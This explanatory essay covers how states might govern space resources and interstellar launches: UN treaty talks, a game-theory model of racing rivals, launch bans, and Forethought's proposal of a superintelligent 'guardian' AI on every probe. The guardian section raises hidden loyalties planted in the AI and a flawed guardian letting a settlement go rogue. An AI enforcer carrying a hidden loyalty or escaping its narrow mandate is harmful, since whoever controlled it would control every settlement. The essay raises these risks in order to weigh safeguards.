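The United Nations treaty covers private companies, which need authorization and continuing supervision from a government. A state that expects its activities to interfere harmfully with those of other states must consult them first, but they cannot veto its plans. States must also report what they are doing, though only as far as "feasible and practicable". The treaty includes no penalty for breaking these rules, and any party can leave on a year's notice.

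Governments have not even agreed on how Article II applies to mining. A United Nations working group is drafting principles on the subject. *Updated draft set of recommended principles for space resource activities* (Freeland and Ahmed, 2025) repeats the ban on national appropriation but puts many disputed phrases in brackets. One bracketed phrase would make clear that the principles create no binding obligations. Another would exclude solar energy from the definition of space resources, although sunlight could power most of the industry in the solar system.

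The group has also discussed a clause under which extracting resources would not in itself count as appropriation. According to Space Renaissance International's *Input to the Working Group on Legal Aspects of Space Resource Activities* (2025), the group's members had not agreed on this by October 2025. At the United Nations' *Committee on the Peaceful Uses of Outer Space, Legal Subcommittee, 65th session* (2026), the group planned up to six further meetings, aiming to reach consensus by 2027.

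MacAskill and Moorhouse think decisions about asteroid mining could set precedents for much larger claims. If whoever extracts a resource may keep it, the owner of a fast enough replicator could take most of a star system without breaking the rule, and the first-mover share would stay close to one.

### Permission to leave the solar system

MacAskill and Moorhouse suggest that international agreements could permit missions beyond the solar system only with a high degree of consensus among countries. A launch without permission would then clearly break the law, and they expect other countries to be more willing to intervene against a clear violation while intervention is still possible. The risk of intervention would act as a penalty on launching early.

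Deadlock would put few galaxies out of reach, but it could do a lot of harm if civilization is in danger at home. If each year brings a one-in-a-thousand chance of a disaster that prevents any launch, a century's delay carries a risk of almost 10% that no probe is ever launched.

A consent rule might also lead countries to divide the stars among themselves. Countries with no chance of winning the race could refuse permission until the leading countries offered them a share. But if a few governments could block every mission, they might demand far more than their share or prevent a launch that nearly everyone wanted. Requiring broad consensus instead of unanimity would reduce this problem, though a country that lost the vote might launch anyway.

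An agreement could delay some limits on taking resources in space until a trigger, such as the space economy reaching 1% of Earth's. Governments might accept this more easily, since they would give up nothing now. However, if space industry doubled every month, it would grow from 1% of Earth's economy to 100% in about seven months. Negotiators would therefore have to settle the rules and the means of enforcing them before the trigger.

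MacAskill and Moorhouse think countries might not object to a clause on missions to other stars because so few people in space law are paying attention to such missions. That makes this a good time to propose the clause. But governments that agreed to it without much thought might abandon it when they saw what was at stake.

### When neither side wants to stop first

Rivals may all prefer a pause and still refuse to be the first to stop. In *Racing to Ruin*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) model this problem with two firms developing a dangerous technology. Each firm's technology improves steadily until the firm stops, and a firm that stops can never restart. A firm's profits rise with its own technology and fall as its rival's improves. Until both firms have stopped, a disaster could permanently wipe out the profits of both, and the risk depends on how far the more advanced firm has gone.

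If each firm immediately sees when the other stops, the race has a ceiling. To find it, suppose the firms are level and one considers going slightly further while the other's technology stays frozen. The ceiling is the point at which the proportional gain in profit no longer exceeds the risk of disaster:

(growth rate of profit from a firm's own progress) = (risk of disaster per year).

In any equilibrium, the race never goes beyond this point, because a firm that stops there knows its rival will see it stop and then have no reason to continue. The race goes at least as far as a firm would go if its rival had never started.

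A race can have a limit and still be extremely dangerous. Fudenberg and Koh give an example in which firms compete for shares of a growing prize. With one set of their parameters, and counting a unit of time as a year, the risk of disaster starts at a rate of 20% a year and keeps growing. A firm whose rival never started would stop after about 1.9 years, with a 44% chance of disaster by then. Two rivals could continue for up to 3.5 years, with a 78% chance of disaster by the end of that time.

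The firms may go past the ceiling if news of a stop takes time to arrive. Whoever stops first falls behind until the other finds out, and the risk of disaster continues in the meantime. Each firm would therefore rather stop second, which makes this a war of attrition. If news is slow enough, there is an equilibrium in which both race until disaster strikes. If news is fast enough, and some conditions on profits and risk hold, the race always ends. The average overshoot then has an upper limit that, for short delays, is roughly proportional to the average delay in the news.

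In another of Fudenberg and Koh's examples, the risk is so high from the start that both firms would stop immediately if news were instant. But if news takes more than 15 years to arrive on average, racing forever becomes an equilibrium.

Each firm may also fear that its rival will never stop. With the same numbers and an average delay of two years, the outcome depends on how likely each firm thinks it is that the other is willing to stop:

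| Chance that the rival is willing to stop | Outcome |
|---|---|
| Below about 9% | Both firms always race until disaster |
| About 9% to 17% | They may stop together at once or race until disaster |
| Above about 17% | Two willing firms are unlikely to race forever if trust is well above this level |

At a 50% chance, two willing firms both race forever at most 4.4% of the time. Firms need so little trust in this example because it assumes a 63% chance of disaster in the first year alone.

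Faster news doesn't always help. Suppose each firm sees a 10% chance that its rival is willing to stop. If news takes two years on average to arrive, they can still stop together. If the average delay falls to 15 months, each would rather keep going until it knows the other has stopped, so neither stops. Stopping first and waiting for the other to follow becomes worthwhile only when the delay is less than about 10 months.

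### Why a launch ban is different

Rivals keeping to a launch ban would face some of the same problems. Each might hold back only if the others did, and each would need to trust the others and learn quickly of any breach. But a firm in the model that stops can't restart, whereas a side that doesn't launch a probe today can launch one tomorrow. The irreversible step with probes is the launch. Fudenberg and Koh leave for future work the case of firms that can restart, and keeping a launch ban is a problem of that kind.

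The model's limit on the overshoot also doesn't apply to probes. In the model, a short delay in the news makes firms go only slightly too far, but at the speed ceiling, a one-day delay could let a cheat secure nearly every star before anyone noticed.

Rivals could bring the situation closer to the model by dismantling their launchers. Suppose rebuilding one takes five years, and inspectors need a year on average to find a secret project, with the same chance of finding it each month. A side that cheated would then have less than a 1% chance of finishing unnoticed. If the inspectors needed five years on average, the chance would be 37%. When the other side can respond before the launch, cheating gains little, and both sides might wait for mature probes, as in the late joint adoption that Fudenberg and Tirole found possible.

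An agreement to dismantle launchers assumes that they are large, specialized machines. If ordinary space industry could send a small probe at close to light speed, there would be no distinctive equipment to dismantle, and inspectors would have to monitor energy use and machinery across the whole solar system.

### If one launch gets through

A ban's most obvious weakness is that a single secret launch might defeat it, but cheating might not be worthwhile early on. Suppose both sides agree to wait for mature probes and then split the stars equally. A side that secretly launches probes of quality q gets s·q instead of 0.5, where s is the leader's share. If s is 75%, cheating isn't worthwhile until quality reaches 67%, after 22 years. The ban therefore becomes harder to keep as probes improve.

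Inspectors also don't have to catch every attempt to cheat. Suppose probes are perfect, a side that cheats successfully gets 99% of the stars, and a side that is caught gets nothing. A 50% chance of being caught is then enough to remove the gain from cheating. If a side that was caught would still end up with a quarter of the stars, the chance would have to be about two-thirds. These figures assume that each side expects the other to comply. A side that thought its rival was about to cheat would have more reason to launch first.

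For distant targets, a ban that ends on the overtaking date needs almost no enforcement, because probes that leave on that date will arrive before any that left secretly earlier. In the example with improving engines, this protects targets a billion light years away until year 138, but a ban that lasts longer loses this protection.

A ban enforced only in the solar system could fail because of one small probe. Reaching most of the reachable galaxies first, directly from the solar system, would take billions of probes, and a launch on that scale would be hard to hide. But one probe could settle the nearest star and build a launcher there, out of the inspectors' sight. Light from that star takes more than four years to reach Earth, so the settlement would typically have a four-year lead in the race for distant galaxies by the time anyone at home saw its launches.

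### A guardian on every probe

Forethought proposes sending the enforcer along with the probe. Similar ideas had circulated for some time among people who study the long-term future. One appears briefly in a supplement to AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, a detailed scenario, offered as a recommendation rather than a prediction, in which the American and Chinese governments delay superintelligence until 2040. The supplement suggests that every probe sent to another star could carry a superintelligent AI to stop the colony from seizing resources that belong to others. Forethought calls this AI a nightwatchman, after the philosopher Robert Nozick's term for a state that does little more than protect people, property and contracts.

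A distant government could not do this job. News of an attack on another galaxy might take millions of years to arrive, and the neighbours might strengthen their own defences instead of punishing the attacker. Forethought cites an observation by Kevin Kohler that historical empires held together when messages took up to about three months.

The guardian would keep overwhelming power within its settlement and watch for any industry or new AI that could threaten its control. It would let a probe leave only if the probe carried a copy of the guardian and met any rules against racing, so each new settlement would have the same enforcer as the one before. If those rules also assigned every star an owner in advance, a launcher would gain no extra territory by arriving early, and the agreement would set the first-mover share.

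Forethought suggests delaying launches until technology is nearly mature, so that the designers know which dangers the guardians must prevent and people have time to choose good rules. However, the first probe capable of winning a race must carry a guardian, because one that leaves later might never catch up. Slow probes and those that cannot copy themselves could leave earlier. Guardians could keep an agreement working far from home, but stopping a rival from launching before the guardians were ready would still require a ban in the solar system.

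Rivals would also have to trust the same guardians. Each might suspect that the other had given them a hidden loyalty, since whoever controlled the guardians would control every settlement. It would help if the rivals designed the guardians together and both could inspect the result. Forethought says it would probably oppose the proposal if nobody could guarantee that the guardians would enforce only a narrow set of rules.

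Even an honest guardian might have a fault, and if every settlement had the same design, they would all share it. Suppose each design has an independent 1% chance of a serious flaw. Using ten designs makes it almost impossible for all of them to be flawed, but raises the chance that at least one is flawed to nearly 10%. Variety is therefore safer if a failure would ruin only the settlements with the flawed design, but a single, thoroughly tested design is safer if one rogue settlement could destroy everything. Forethought mentions vacuum decay as a possible danger of this kind. It is a change in the state of space that would spread at light speed and destroy all matter in its path. Nobody knows whether anyone could trigger it.

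The guardians might need to watch every large industrial site around every star, which many people would see as a serious loss of freedom. Forethought replies that they could leave settlers alone in most other matters and switch themselves off once cosmic expansion had put the galaxies out of each other's reach. By then a disaster in one galaxy could no longer spread to the rest, although its rulers could still cause great suffering within it.

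### Rules that are hard to change

An agreement strong enough to last for millions of years could also preserve its makers' mistakes. *Contra AI 2040 on permanent inequality* objects that the future described in AI 2040 and its space supplement would turn the wealth people had before AGI into permanent ownership of the cosmos. Some people would buy up others' galaxies, and those left without any would be a permanent underclass, though a rich one by today's standards.

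People have sold similar claims too cheaply before. In the 1990s, the Russian government gave every citizen vouchers for a share of the national wealth. According to Forethought, most people sold them almost immediately for very little, and a small group of insiders became extremely rich. To prevent a repeat, Forethought suggests limiting how much of their future resources people can trade away, perhaps to 10%, and letting impartial judges or AI systems cancel deals that were clearly unwise when made.

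Governments could also sign agreements that expire. Forethought's example covers only the resources likely to be useful within 20 years, after which the parties would negotiate again. The Antarctic Treaty of 1959 allowed for a review after 30 years, partly because its signatories didn't know how valuable the continent's resources would be. But as an agreement neared its end, launchers might race to build up their strength before the next negotiation. A side that had pulled far ahead by then could also demand much better terms.

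Guardians could accept new rules from home until cosmic expansion cut off the messages, but it would be hard to decide who may change the rules. The process would have to be strict enough to stop a faction from rewriting them to suit itself, yet flexible enough that settlers weren't stuck with rules everyone had come to regret. Some rules might also be impossible to write today. A comment on the *AI 2040* scenario quotes the scenario's space supplement as acknowledging that advanced AI might have to work out exactly what a ban on torture and slavery should cover.

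If settled stars are easy to defend, a race without an agreement would also divide the stars permanently, and nobody would have chosen the division.

Governments could follow both of Forethought's proposals by settling the shares first and leaving the guardians' rules on how to use them for later. A deal on shares works best early, while the rules need long reflection. Agreeing on the shares would be enough to remove most of the reason to race, even before the rules are settled.

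The rivals could also test the arrangement before anyone leaves the solar system. A reader's comment on Forethought's proposal suggests doing this by increasing people's resources tenfold at a time and seeing what goes wrong. It would take roughly nine such steps to reach each person's share of the Sun's total output. Mistakes would be much easier to correct while radio messages could still reach everyone within a few hours. But the rivals would become much more powerful with each step, so they would have to keep checking that neither had become strong enough to break the agreement and launch alone.
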